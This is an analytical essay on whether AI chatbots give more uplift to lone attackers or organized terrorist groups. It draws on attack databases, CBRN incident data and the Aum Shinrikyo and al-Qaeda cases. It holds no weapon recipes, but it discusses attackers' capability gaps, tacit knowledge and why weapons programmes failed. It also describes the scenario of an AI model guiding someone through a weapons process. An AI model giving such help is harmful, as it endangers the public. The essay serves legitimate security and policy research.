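# Does AI assistance matter most for lone attackers or for organized groups?

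## Lone attackers, organized groups and the four capability gaps

Terrorism researchers divide non-state attackers who plan mass violence into lone attackers and organized groups, with small independent cells in between. Chatbots that can explain, plan and troubleshoot became publicly available in late 2022, and researchers, officials and AI companies have since disagreed about which kind of attacker has more to gain from them. A chatbot might give a lone attacker help close to that of a well-informed colleague, and it might give an organization that already has money, premises and recruits the one piece of advice it lacked. The answer affects whom security services watch and which users AI companies' safeguards have to stop.

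### Who counts as a lone attacker

A lone attacker prepares and carries out an attack without members of an organization taking part, even if other people shaped the attacker's views. An autonomous cell is two or a few people who act together without direction from a larger organization. An organized group has leaders, divided roles and shared resources, and is defined more by this structure than by its size. Examples include sects, terrorist organizations and insurgencies.

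Researchers have never agreed on how many people a "lone" attack can involve. Spaaij and Hamm (2014), in *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism*, compared the definitions then in use. Becker's admits only an individual who plans and executes an attack without any collaboration. Simon's allows minimal support from one or two other people. Hewitt's defines a terrorist group as having at least four members, so pairs and trios count as lone attackers. The choice of definition can create an apparent trend. A study by Teich reported a dramatic rise in injuries from lone attacks, but every injury in its figures for 2010 to 2013 came from the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Two brothers carried out that bombing, and the rise disappears if it is excluded. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, likewise puts individuals and unaffiliated cells into one category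 in its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, where that category made up 14 percent of the perpetrators.

Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) argue in *End of the Lone Wolf* that even pairs should not count as lone attackers, because peer pressure and leader-follower relations come into play once two people prepare an attack together. Research on AI has a further reason to separate pairs from individuals. Two people can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, and a chatbot might give the same benefit to someone with no partner. A dataset that mixes pairs with individuals obscures the difference between attackers with and without a partner.

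The phrase "lone wolf" began among American right-wing extremists, and some police officials think it glamorizes the people it describes. Schuurman and colleagues add that it suggests a cunning and an isolation that most such attackers do not have. In their 125 cases from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, 78 percent of the attackers had encountered outside encouragement or justification for violence, and just under a third had concrete help with their preparations. Timothy McVeigh, whose bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, had such help from Terry Nichols. Schuurman and colleagues therefore prefer a continuum from the truly lone to the group. Spaaij and Hamm also see merit in a sliding scale, with separate measures of how independently a person acts, who makes the decisions and how clear the motive is. But they still want a firm line between individuals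 and cells, because cases cannot be vetted consistently without one.

The Islamic State's remote planners show how hard it is to draw that line online. In the plots that HSToday describes as "virtually planned", an operative of the organization gave encouragement, instructions or advice through sustained online contact to an attacker who had never trained or fought with it. An analysis in Lawfare counted 57 such plots between 2014 and 2020. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* treats them as a hybrid of the networked plot and the inspired lone attack. If the operative only gave encouragement, the attacker can reasonably be called lone. If the operative worked through the preparations with the attacker, the attack belongs nearer the organized end of the scale. Police sting operations raise the opposite problem, because the suspect believes he has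 a comrade who is actually an undercover agent. Spaaij and Hamm found 15 such cases in the United States from 2001 to 2013, a quarter of all the cases recorded as lone in those years.

Someone who prepares an attack with help only from a chatbot is still a lone attacker, no matter how much of a colleague's work the chatbot does, because a chatbot is neither a comrade nor an agent.

### What an attacker can lack

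A capability gap is the difference between what an attack requires and what the attacker can do. The gap can be in planning, technical knowledge, acquisition (getting the money, materials, equipment, premises and people the plan needs) or execution (the practical work of preparing and carrying out the attack).

Anyone who sets out to build a wooden rowing boat at home faces the same four gaps. Planning means choosing a boat that suits the builder's time and skill and putting the jobs in a sensible order. Technical knowledge means understanding how the parts hold together and keep the water out. Acquisition means getting timber, tools, a long enough shed and a friend to help hold the planks. Execution means cutting, bending and fastening the wood. Many home builders leave a boat unfinished even though they understand how to build one.

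Now suppose the builder can learn from a book, a chatbot or a master boatbuilder. The book gives every reader the same text. The chatbot can answer questions about this boat and this mistake at any hour. The master watches the learner work and notices mistakes before the learner knows to ask about them. Much of the master's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from a practitioner and which written instructions do not fully convey.

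One of the main disputes is over how much tacit knowledge a chatbot can pass on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects it to pass on a good deal. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares the danger to technical support, with a model leading a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something went wrong. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian are more doubtful. Their 2026 brief for CSIS, a Washington research institute, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, counts tacit knowledge among the major constraints that remain on biological weapons, along with laboratories, materials and organizational competence. They and Amodei may disagree partly because the term is broad. It covers troubleshooting, which an expert can put into words once somebody describes the problem, as well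 as manual skill, which is much harder to teach through conversation.

Uplift is the improvement that AI gives a person over what the same person could do with other available help, such as a search engine. A novice who builds a boat with a chatbot's help has not shown uplift, because a book might have been enough. To measure uplift, a researcher would give chatbots to some novices and only the usual sources to others, then compare the boats. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case without AI, and nobody can observe it for a single case. Investigators who find chatbot conversations on a suspect's phone have established that the suspect used a chatbot, but it is usually harder to establish whether the plot would have gone just as far without it.

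*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, examines what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. It finds that in research and planning, cases so far show gains in efficiency, not new capabilities. This distinction is a useful check on stories that treat every use of a chatbot as a breakthrough, but it is less firm than it looks, because saving time can determine whether a project gets finished. If a chatbot halved the work, an attacker who tires easily, or who has little time before the police notice him, could complete preparations that he otherwise would not.

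### Substitution and complementarity

The substitution hypothesis is that AI takes the place of missing accomplices, and so favours lone attackers. Neumann (2026), in *The New Grey Zone*, recalls that twenty years ago researchers thought of terrorist attacks mainly as the work of several people who each contributed a distinct skill, such as financing, reconnaissance or target selection. A lone attacker has to supply all of these skills, often without having chosen to work alone. Schuurman and colleagues mention Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 and who seems to have continued alone only after failing to recruit others, and David Copeland, the London nail bomber of 1999, who may have tried to form a cell first. Accomplices also increase the risk of detection, because any of them can talk and police can intercept their messages. If software could do their share of the thinking,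 a lone attacker would get some of the benefits of a group with less of that risk.

Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the same person rarely has both. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years in disciplined training and has a career to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill lacks the skill. He argues that powerful AI would change this by giving the loner the expert's ability. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier similarly connects long training with the rarity of murderous doctors and terrorist engineers. People who get the ability without the training are often outside any profession and its norms.

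Some evidence suggests that AI can stand in for a colleague, though it comes from a very different kind of work. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each individual or pair spent a working day on a real product problem, and experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. The table shows how far the average scores were above those of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread).

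| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

AI thus raised individuals by 0.37 and pairs by only about 0.15, a gain that was not distinguishable from chance. Among staff for whom product development was not a core job, having a partner added almost nothing, while AI raised a person working alone by 0.32. This is the pattern we would expect if AI substitutes for a partner. However, the result covers little beyond planning and knowledge, because participants produced a written proposal and did not have to buy anything, build anything or keep a secret. AI also did not supply everything that a partner does. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for those who used it.

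The contrary hypothesis, complementarity, is that AI adds most where people, money and equipment are already present, and so favours the group. Its strongest argument is that an ambitious attack needs planning, knowledge, acquisition and execution all at once, so its chance of success is more like the product of the four than their sum, and is near zero if any one of them is. Perfect instructions are little help to someone with no premises, money or practical experience, while an organization that has all of these and lacks one piece of knowledge can use it as soon as AI supplies it. CSIS argues that advanced operations in general typically need trust, coordination, financing and real-world experience, and that AI may improve the planning but "does not replace organizational infrastructure".

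The likely behavior of attackers raises doubts about both hypotheses. Amodei concedes that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process lasting months, though he replies that ideologically motivated terrorists often have it. He also concedes that experts may become able to do more damage than before. Many lone attackers choose methods so simple that they need little additional knowledge; Neumann notes that those in Europe have typically used knives or vehicles. CSIS describes groups as conservative organizations that prefer dependable methods, because a failed innovation wastes money and a long experiment invites surveillance. The groups best able to benefit from new advice may therefore not want to try it.

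Both hypotheses can be true, but of different attacks, depending on which gap was holding the attacker back. If it was knowledge, and one person could manage the rest, the substitution hypothesis fits better. If it was acquisition or execution, advice alone changes little for a person working alone. Even a single tool can show both effects. According to Schneier, AI systems for cyberattacks all work better when skilled people use them, but they increasingly work with only minimal prompting.

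### What "matters most" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. One option is the relative gain in capability, meaning how many times more effective or more likely to succeed AI makes a given kind of attacker. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Such a ratio doesn't show how likely the attacker was to succeed without AI, and a novice who started with almost no chance would still have almost none after it doubled.

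Added expected harm takes the starting point into account. It multiplies the damage an attack would do by its probability, then sums the increase in that product across everyone who might attempt one. The number of potential attackers therefore matters. Lone attackers have carried out most attacks in Europe since the late 2010s, and a slight improvement across many of them could add more expected harm than a large improvement in a few organizations. But it might not, because group attacks have killed more people on average.

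The worst case, a separate quantity, is the most destructive attack that kind of attacker could achieve, however improbable. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, draws a similar contrast between a capability floor and a ceiling. He thinks the debate has focused too much on the ceiling, and that AI will soon let small groups and individuals carry out modest, well-aimed attacks that they couldn't before. He discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety tools to AI developers. Amodei focuses mainly on the ceiling. He fears the lone attacker because one success might kill millions, though he thinks such attacks probably wouldn't follow as soon as they became possible.

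So a lone novice may gain the most in proportion, while help to organizations may add more to expected harm unless there are enough novices to outweigh them. In the worst case, an attacker's motive may matter more than the size of the group. CSIS expects only a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers, and thinks most terrorist organizations have reasons to avoid a large biological attack, which might kill their own supporters. It sees a greater danger from those who want mass death for its own sake, such as nihilistic individuals and cults.

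## What attack databases show about lone attackers and groups

Any estimate of the harm AI could add has to start from how often lone attackers and groups succeeded without it, and how many people they killed. Researchers get these figures from databases of attacks, which they build mainly from news reports and court records. Organizations account for most recorded cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where missing technical knowledge should matter most. For conventional attacks, lone attackers appear deadlier in most studies of the United States, but organizations appear deadlier in most studies that include other countries.

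### CBRN plots and attacks

Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, compared lone attackers and autonomous cells with formal terrorist organizations, using data on 458 CBRN events from 1990 to 2011, including plots that never became attacks. Lone attackers and cells made up about 14 percent of the perpetrators. Their plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organizations, but they were somewhat more likely to get as far as an attack. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports that 51 percent of events involving lone attackers and cells reached that stage, compared with 42 percent of those involving organizations.

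Lone attackers could have finished more often without being more capable. Ackerman and Pinson found that they largely fitted their ambitions to their abilities, and someone who attempts only what he can already do should finish more often than an organization attempting something hard. The nine-point gap could also easily have arisen by chance, since lone attackers and cells account for only about 64 events if 14 percent of perpetrators corresponds to 14 percent of events. Pinson concluded that these attackers "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", though she and Ackerman did think they could cause mass disruption.

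If lone attackers choose plans to match their abilities, AI might change what they attempt as well as how often they succeed. Someone who believed a chatbot had made him more capable might try a plan he would otherwise have ruled out. Such attackers might fail more often than earlier ones and still be more dangerous on average.

START has since extended the data. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) describes 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Individuals were responsible for 14.2 percent of the events, cells of two to nine people for 7.8 percent and formal groups for 64.4 percent, with the type of perpetrator unknown in the rest. Individuals and cells together make up 22 percent, compared with 14 percent in the earlier data. The difference may not reflect a trend, because START also revised its coding and added older cases.

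Binder's report argues that researchers have for decades confused insurgents' use of CBRN weapons with terrorists' use. At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 percent, took place close to an active insurgency in time and place. Insurgents often have more resources than terrorist groups and a more stable place to work. Part of the organizations' lead may therefore come from forces that resemble small armies, so the lead is weak evidence of what a secret group of a dozen people could do. Many events can also come from very few capable groups. A few organizations produced most of the peaks in the data: the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Chinese authorities attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group.

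The proportions change again when the data include criminals. START's companion database lists 541 people, going back to 1932, and includes those with no political cause. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives. Twelve individuals in this database, all with criminal motives, carried out plots that killed at least five people each, 203 in all. Binder could confirm an advanced education for only one of the twelve. A comparison restricted to terrorists therefore omits the deadliest lone users of these weapons. In a separate pilot database of 71 purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, individuals were responsible for 87 percent. Binder was struck by how many of those events involved insiders, who already had access to what they needed, which a chatbot cannot give an outsider.

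### Conventional attacks in the United States

According to CNA (2025), an American research organization, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone attackers were the most lethal threat from domestic violent extremists. The agencies cited these attackers' ability to radicalize on their own and get weapons easily.

In *An Empirical Examination on the Severity of Lone-Actor Terrorist Attacks*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2023) used 230 terrorist homicide incidents to test whether lone attackers are more dangerous than those who act with others. They chose homicides because some movements deliberately avoid casualties, and they wanted only attackers who had meant to kill. For every death caused by a lone attacker, people acting with others but outside any clear group caused 0.40, and members of informal or formal groups caused just over 0.60. With injuries included,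 the figures fell to slightly more than 0.20 and roughly 0.30. They repeated the analysis without the attacks of 11 September 2001, without the Oklahoma City bombing, and without either. Lone attackers remained deadlier each time, but most of the differences in deaths were marginal, while the difference in total casualties was much clearer.

These ratios do not measure everything a group contributes. Turner and colleagues adjusted them for the type of weapon and the number of perpetrators, but people may join groups partly to gain access to more weapons and accomplices. Their sample also excludes anyone who tried to kill and failed, and failure is the outcome a capability gap would most often produce.

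*Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025) scores 320 domestic extremists who carried out attacks between 2001 and 2020 on the strength of their ties to other extremists, rather than dividing them sharply into lone and group attackers. The scores use 20 variables, such as accomplices, recruitment and training. Most fell in the middle of the range, which supports the idea of a continuum between lone and group attackers. The table divides the offenders into quarters by score.

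| Ties to other extremists | Average killed | Average killed or injured |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Second quarter | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Strongest quarter | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The gunman in the 2017 Las Vegas shooting accounts for much of the top row. He killed 60 people, and his attack caused 927 of the casualties in the data. He must belong to the weakest quarter, because each of the other quarters has fewer than 200 casualties in total. Without him, the weakest quarter's averages would fall to about 1.0 killed and 3.9 killed or injured. Investigators never established his motive, so it is doubtful whether he was a terrorist. However, McBride and colleagues used statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme cases, and the weakest quarter still stood out.

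Intention explains more of the pattern. More than half of the offenders harmed nobody. Environmental and animal rights extremists tended to have strong ties to one another, and the 37 offenders who attacked for those causes killed and injured no one. When McBride and colleagues looked only at the 114 cases with casualties, the differences in deaths were no longer significant, although the quarter with the weakest ties still had more casualties than the two quarters with the strongest. Organized American extremists therefore look weak in the table partly because of restraint. The pattern might be different if the database included Islamist extremists, whom it excludes because their ideology did not originate in the United States.

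A group's main handicap in the United States may be getting caught. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2015), in *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism*, used the American Terrorism Study to examine 268 people indicted in federal terrorism cases and linked to 264 incidents. They sorted loners into three types by their ties to groups and how much help they had preparing and carrying out attacks. Lone attackers took fewer preparatory steps than group members, travelled farther to prepare and attack, and avoided arrest for longer. Fewer steps give the police fewer chances to notice a plot. They may also just mean that the attack was simple, and a simple attack leaves less for a human or AI adviser to improve.

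### Why studies of other countries find the reverse

Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared terrorist attacks in 15 developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Attacks by organizations were generally far more lethal than other attacks, but in the United States lone attackers were deadlier. Phillips attributes the exception to strong American counterterrorism, which makes organized attacks harder to carry out.

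Another possible explanation is easier access to guns. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites an average of 0.62 deaths per incident for lone attackers and about 1.60 for groups, and suggests that access to firearms may account for the American exception. In the 15 countries covered by *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2010), lone attackers used firearms in 24 American cases and in only 10 cases from the other fourteen countries combined. Lone attackers in Europe also killed mostly with firearms, which caused 89 percent of the deaths from their attacks in 30 countries between 2000 and 2014, compared with 4 percent for explosives (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016, *Lone-Actor Terrorism*).

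The two explanations have different implications for AI, but they are hard to separate because the United States has both strong counterterrorism and easy access to guns. If guns make American lone attackers deadly, the gap that matters most is in acquiring weapons, and a person who can buy an effective weapon needs little advice. If counterterrorism is the reason, working alone is an advantage in itself, which favours the substitution hypothesis.

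Organizations can also make the same tactic deadlier. In *Competing to Kill*, Alakoc (2017) compared suicide attacks by lone attackers with those involving organizations and found that the organizations' attacks were more lethal. Alakoc had expected this, reasoning that organizations use material and other incentives to keep bombers loyal to the mission. That loyalty does not fit neatly into any of the four capability gaps.

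Definitions also account for some of the disagreement. Spaaij counted only individuals acting without outside direction, and attributed to them 72 of 5,646 terrorist incidents between 1968 and 2007, or 1.28 percent. Hewitt, who also counted pairs and trios, attributed 26 percent of deaths from American terrorism between 1978 and 1999 to unaffiliated attackers. The two figures also cover different countries, and one is a share of incidents while the other is a share of deaths. Still, the treatment of pairs can have a large effect by itself, because Spaaij's rule excludes the Oklahoma City bombing, in which Nichols helped McVeigh. Spaaij's count is probably too low outside the United States, because his main source recorded only international incidents there before 1998.

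Under any definition, a few very deadly attacks can change the average number of deaths a lot. According to Chatham House's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2016), the 72 lone attacks in the European data killed 195 people, but two-thirds of the attacks killed nobody. Anders Breivik, who attacked in Norway in 2011, killed 77 of the 195. Leaving him out reduces the average from 2.7 deaths per attack to 1.7.

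Deaths per attack also exclude the plots that police stopped. Suppose police stop eight of ten group plots and the other two kill ten people each, while five of ten lone plots go ahead and kill three people each. Groups then kill more than three times as many people per attack, but only a third more per plot (2.0 against 1.5). A study that counts only completed attacks can therefore show a much larger gap between groups and lone attackers than one that counts every known plot.

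*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used confidential risk assessments of 143 convicted attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021, including people whose plots were foiled. According to Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (2024), 30 percent of the 44 lone attackers completed their planned attacks, compared with 40 percent of the 20 who acted in pairs and 41 percent of the 79 who acted in groups. Police and security services stopped most plots of all three kinds.

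These figures fit the view that a partner helps, and they count against the common assumption that lone attackers are the hardest to stop. But a difference of 11 points in samples this small could be due to chance. The study also counts convicted people rather than plots, so a group plot appears once for each convicted member, and attackers who died in their attacks are left out.

### What attack records cannot show

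Ellis and colleagues warn that their database misses plots that attackers abandoned or the authorities disrupted early. A person who considers an attack, finds it too difficult and tells nobody leaves no record. Such cases matter more than most to the question of AI, because they include the people who were stopped by a lack of capability. The bias may also differ between groups and lone attackers. A group's abandoned plan can come to light through a defector, a captured document or an intercepted message, whereas a lone attacker's may exist only in his head.

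Few abandoned CBRN plots have become public. Binder counts 32, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have explored a CBRN weapon first and dropped the idea. If so, databases classify some people as content with simple weapons when they had wanted a CBRN weapon.

Attack databases record the weapon an attacker used, but seldom the one he wanted. In HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, which covers 923 lone attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024, knives and similar weapons are by far the most common, and only about 28 percent of the attacks killed anyone. This could reflect inability, or equally a preference for a method that is cheap, quick and unlikely to go wrong. Schuurman and colleagues leave both possibilities open, describing the 55 lone attackers they studied as "preferring, or being forced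 to adopt", unsophisticated methods. They also suggest that some attackers may choose their goal to suit the means they already have. AI would make little difference to attackers who preferred a simple method, but it might matter a great deal to those who used one because they couldn't manage the method they wanted.

Databases often lack even basic facts about attackers' capability. START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in its database. Its cases also come disproportionately from the United States, probably because American courts publish more. McBride and colleagues found less information about offenders whose attacks attracted little news coverage, so the best-documented attackers tend to be the most successful. Changes in official attention also make trends hard to read. CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* notes that Europol's annual reports first mentioned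 lone attackers in 2008, and only briefly, but gave them a separate subsection by 2012. CIDOB treats this as confirmation that the threat was growing, although closer attention could also have produced some of the recorded growth.

Nearly all of these data predate public chatbots, with Spaaij's ending in 2007, Phillips's in 2010, Ackerman and Pinson's in 2011, and McBride and colleagues' in 2020. The START and HSToday datasets extend into 2024, but neither analysis compares attackers who used chatbots with those who did not. Since 2021, every CBRN attack in START's database has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. HSToday reports a sharp rise in lone attacks in 2024, but this is weak evidence of an AI effect because about half of its cases come from Israel and Palestine, where war began in October 2023. Without those cases, lone attacks returned only partway to their level before the low of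 2020 and 2021.

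## Where organized groups fell short: Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Organizations have been behind most of the CBRN plots and attacks recorded in databases, but the databases don't explain why so few of those attacks killed many people. Discussion of that question focuses mostly on two organizations. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, killed people with a nerve agent in 1994 and 1995. Al-Qaeda talked about such weapons for years and achieved almost nothing with them. Aum is the more informative case because most of what it attempted failed even though it had money, premises, scientists and several years to work.

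### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it lacked

Aum began as a yoga school in the 1980s and came to teach that a final catastrophe was near. By the early 1990s it had as many as 50,000 members, according to Weber's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* (2024). For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders about the sect's weapons programmes. They know things that nobody else does, but they were describing their own organization's crimes some fifteen years later. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American strategy, cautions that there is still no comprehensive account of what Aum did.

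Acquiring what it needed was Aum Shinrikyo's smallest difficulty. Followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and the sect had a purpose-built laboratory. Its purchases did not attract the authorities' attention before its first deadly attack. The National Academies call its capability remarkable because making that much nerve agent would ordinarily require a state's backing.

Aum's technical knowledge was uneven. It recruited chemists with advanced degrees, but its chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the work required. The chemists eventually produced a weapon that killed people, but the biologists did not. Presenting his team's findings, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that biological work needs "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training in chemistry can follow written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical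 Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum was persistent and unrealistic in its planning. It tried to use biological weapons against the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Every attempt failed, but Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that this did not dissuade Aum. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone attackers mostly fit their ambitions to their abilities. Aum's ambitions exceeded its abilities, but it could keep trying because a rich organization can survive a string of failures that would exhaust one person's savings and patience.

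The sect failed most often in execution. In one accident a member fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. The chemical programme got much further. The National Academies count ten chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, two of which caused nearly all the casualties. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, the attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed 8 people and injured 140. The Tokyo subway attack in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020, according to infonews.ca's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

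The number of injured in Tokyo makes the weapon look more powerful than the hospital records do. Of the 3,227 people who went to hospital, 493 were admitted, and one account quoted by the National Academies attributes most of the pressure on hospitals to people with psychological symptoms. The security analyst Peter Bergen concludes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that Aum had a weapon of mass disruption but never a true weapon of mass destruction. However, the Tokyo death toll is an imperfect measure of Aum's capability, because the sect apparently launched the attack as a diversion from an imminent police raid.

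### Al-Qaeda's ambitions

Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist whom Pakistan's nuclear programme had dismissed in 1999 for his militant views. Bin Laden told him that al-Qaeda had the material for a nuclear weapon, and Mahmood drew a sketch of a bomb. Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. Two months after the attacks, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that permitted the use of such weapons against American civilians.

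None of this amounted to a working programme. The table lists five of the organizations that most often pursued or used chemical weapons between 1990 and 2020, according to the National Academies, which used START's data.

| Organization | Incidents of interest, pursuit or use | Incidents of use |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | 43 | 31 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 28 | 16 |
| Chechen rebels | 28 | 7 |
| Taliban | 18 | 17 |
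| Al-Qaeda | 16 | Not among the nine most frequent users |

Al-Qaeda is not on the list of users, which includes a group with only two recorded uses, so it can have had very few, if any. The counts are rough. Aum has 16 uses here but ten attacks in the same volume's case study, and almost every recorded Taliban incident ended in use, perhaps because nobody recorded the ones that didn't. In the wider data, most perpetrators who tried to make a chemical weapon, alone or in a team, produced one of some sort. Going from a crude weapon to one that kills large numbers of people has been harder.

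Al-Qaeda's successors in Iraq and Syria did not manage that step either, though they had far more freedom to work. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of crude chemical bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network responsible, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chemical did not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that group, had about 30,000 fighters and at its height ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It ran a more ambitious chemical programme between 2015 and 2017, but even with its money, territory and recruits, its products were inferior to those of the armies of the First World War.

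Al-Qaeda is weaker evidence about capability because it is unclear how hard it tried. Bin Laden had reason to exaggerate if he wanted to deter an American attack. The organization also had methods that already worked. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of book reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), Philip Egert points out that terrorist organizations weigh a weapon that might work at some unknown date against a cheap conventional attack on a date they choose. If al-Qaeda reasoned this way, it fell short partly because it lacked interest, and better advice would have helped only if it changed that calculation.

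Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda considered biological weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko, came to suspect that such American statements were a trick to make terrorist groups waste their time. Warnings about AI could attract attackers in the same way. One of Egert's fellow reviewers, Alexander Montgomery, sees an advantage in this, since groups that pursue a weapon they cannot make waste their resources and reveal their intentions. His argument depends on those groups remaining unable to make the weapon.

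### Why resources did not turn into weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, offers the most developed explanation. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that having information and experts does not guarantee success. The outcome also depends on how an organization divides the work, manages its staff and lets them learn from one another. She finds the same constraints in large programmes, such as those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and in small ones, such as those of South Africa and Aum.

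Her first barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions do not fully convey. She divides it more finely than most people debating AI do. Two people can put some of it into words once they work side by side. Some is personal and partly unconscious, so the expert does not know that a particular habit matters. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no member ever had all of it.

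Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet case in which even professionals with state backing struggled to produce a biological weapon from its designers' instructions. A factory in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive written protocols for a weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but its staff took five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and they then needed years of further experiments to adapt the process to their own site.

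Management was a separate problem. Aum's senior leaders ran its weapons projects themselves, even driving the trucks that carried the equipment. This gave the projects priority, but according to CNAS it also meant that the leaders were reporting on work their own standing depended on, and they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Fear made it even harder to tell him that a favourite project had failed. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records killings of dissidents and kidnappings of members who tried to leave.

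In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds similar habits in the covert programmes of Iraq and South Africa. These programmes chose people for loyalty over competence, arranged the work to avoid detection, and made scientific decisions under threat. According to Egert's summary, these weaknesses were worse in Aum, which had no state support.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty because scientists solve problems by talking to colleagues, and a covert programme restricts whom they can talk to. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where secrecy and political interference led staff to follow "correct" procedures for their own sake and sometimes to fake results. Secrecy plausibly hampered Aum too, but its effects there are harder to separate from those of fear and favouritism, because the same few leaders controlled both the information and the punishments.

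The evidence for haste is weaker. Aum spent years on its weapons and kept returning to failed projects, which an impatient group would be unlikely to do. Only its last major attack was clearly rushed, because of pressure from the police.

### Police pressure and informants

Larger groups have more skills and money, but they also leave more for the police to find. Aum had suppliers, enemies, defectors, neighbours who complained and a long record of other crimes. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Kakimi Takashi, the official who oversaw the national investigation, shows how much the police knew before the Tokyo attack.

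By early August 1994, police had learned that the casualties in Matsumoto included a judge hearing a civil case about Aum, and that an affiliate of the sect had bought chemicals relevant to making sarin. On 16 November, forensic scientists confirmed traces of sarin near an Aum facility. Police did not raid the sect until 22 March 1995, because officials feared for their officers' lives, needed help from the military, and had no case in Tokyo that would let the capital's large force of investigators take part. The National Academies add that Japanese law protected registered religious bodies and that Aum fought every challenge in court.

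The abduction and death of a man in February 1995 finally brought in the Tokyo police. His sister belonged to Aum, and the sect wanted money from him. Better scientific advice would not have prevented the police search, because the grounds for it were an ordinary violent crime. A follower had also tipped off police about the 1989 disappearance of a lawyer and his family. But six followers served in the Tokyo police, so Aum may have had warning of the search. It attacked the subway two days before the date the police had set.

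CNAS describes the police pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", yet reports that occasional police action made the group shelve its weapons programmes several times. This seems to be because people running a secret programme react to the fear of discovery as much as to discovery itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that programmes in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum stopped work, moved equipment or destroyed documents when they expected inspectors or police. Aum lost some of its tacit knowledge when it moved from Tokyo to the area around Mount Fuji, since know-how is tied to a particular site and way of working as well as to particular people.

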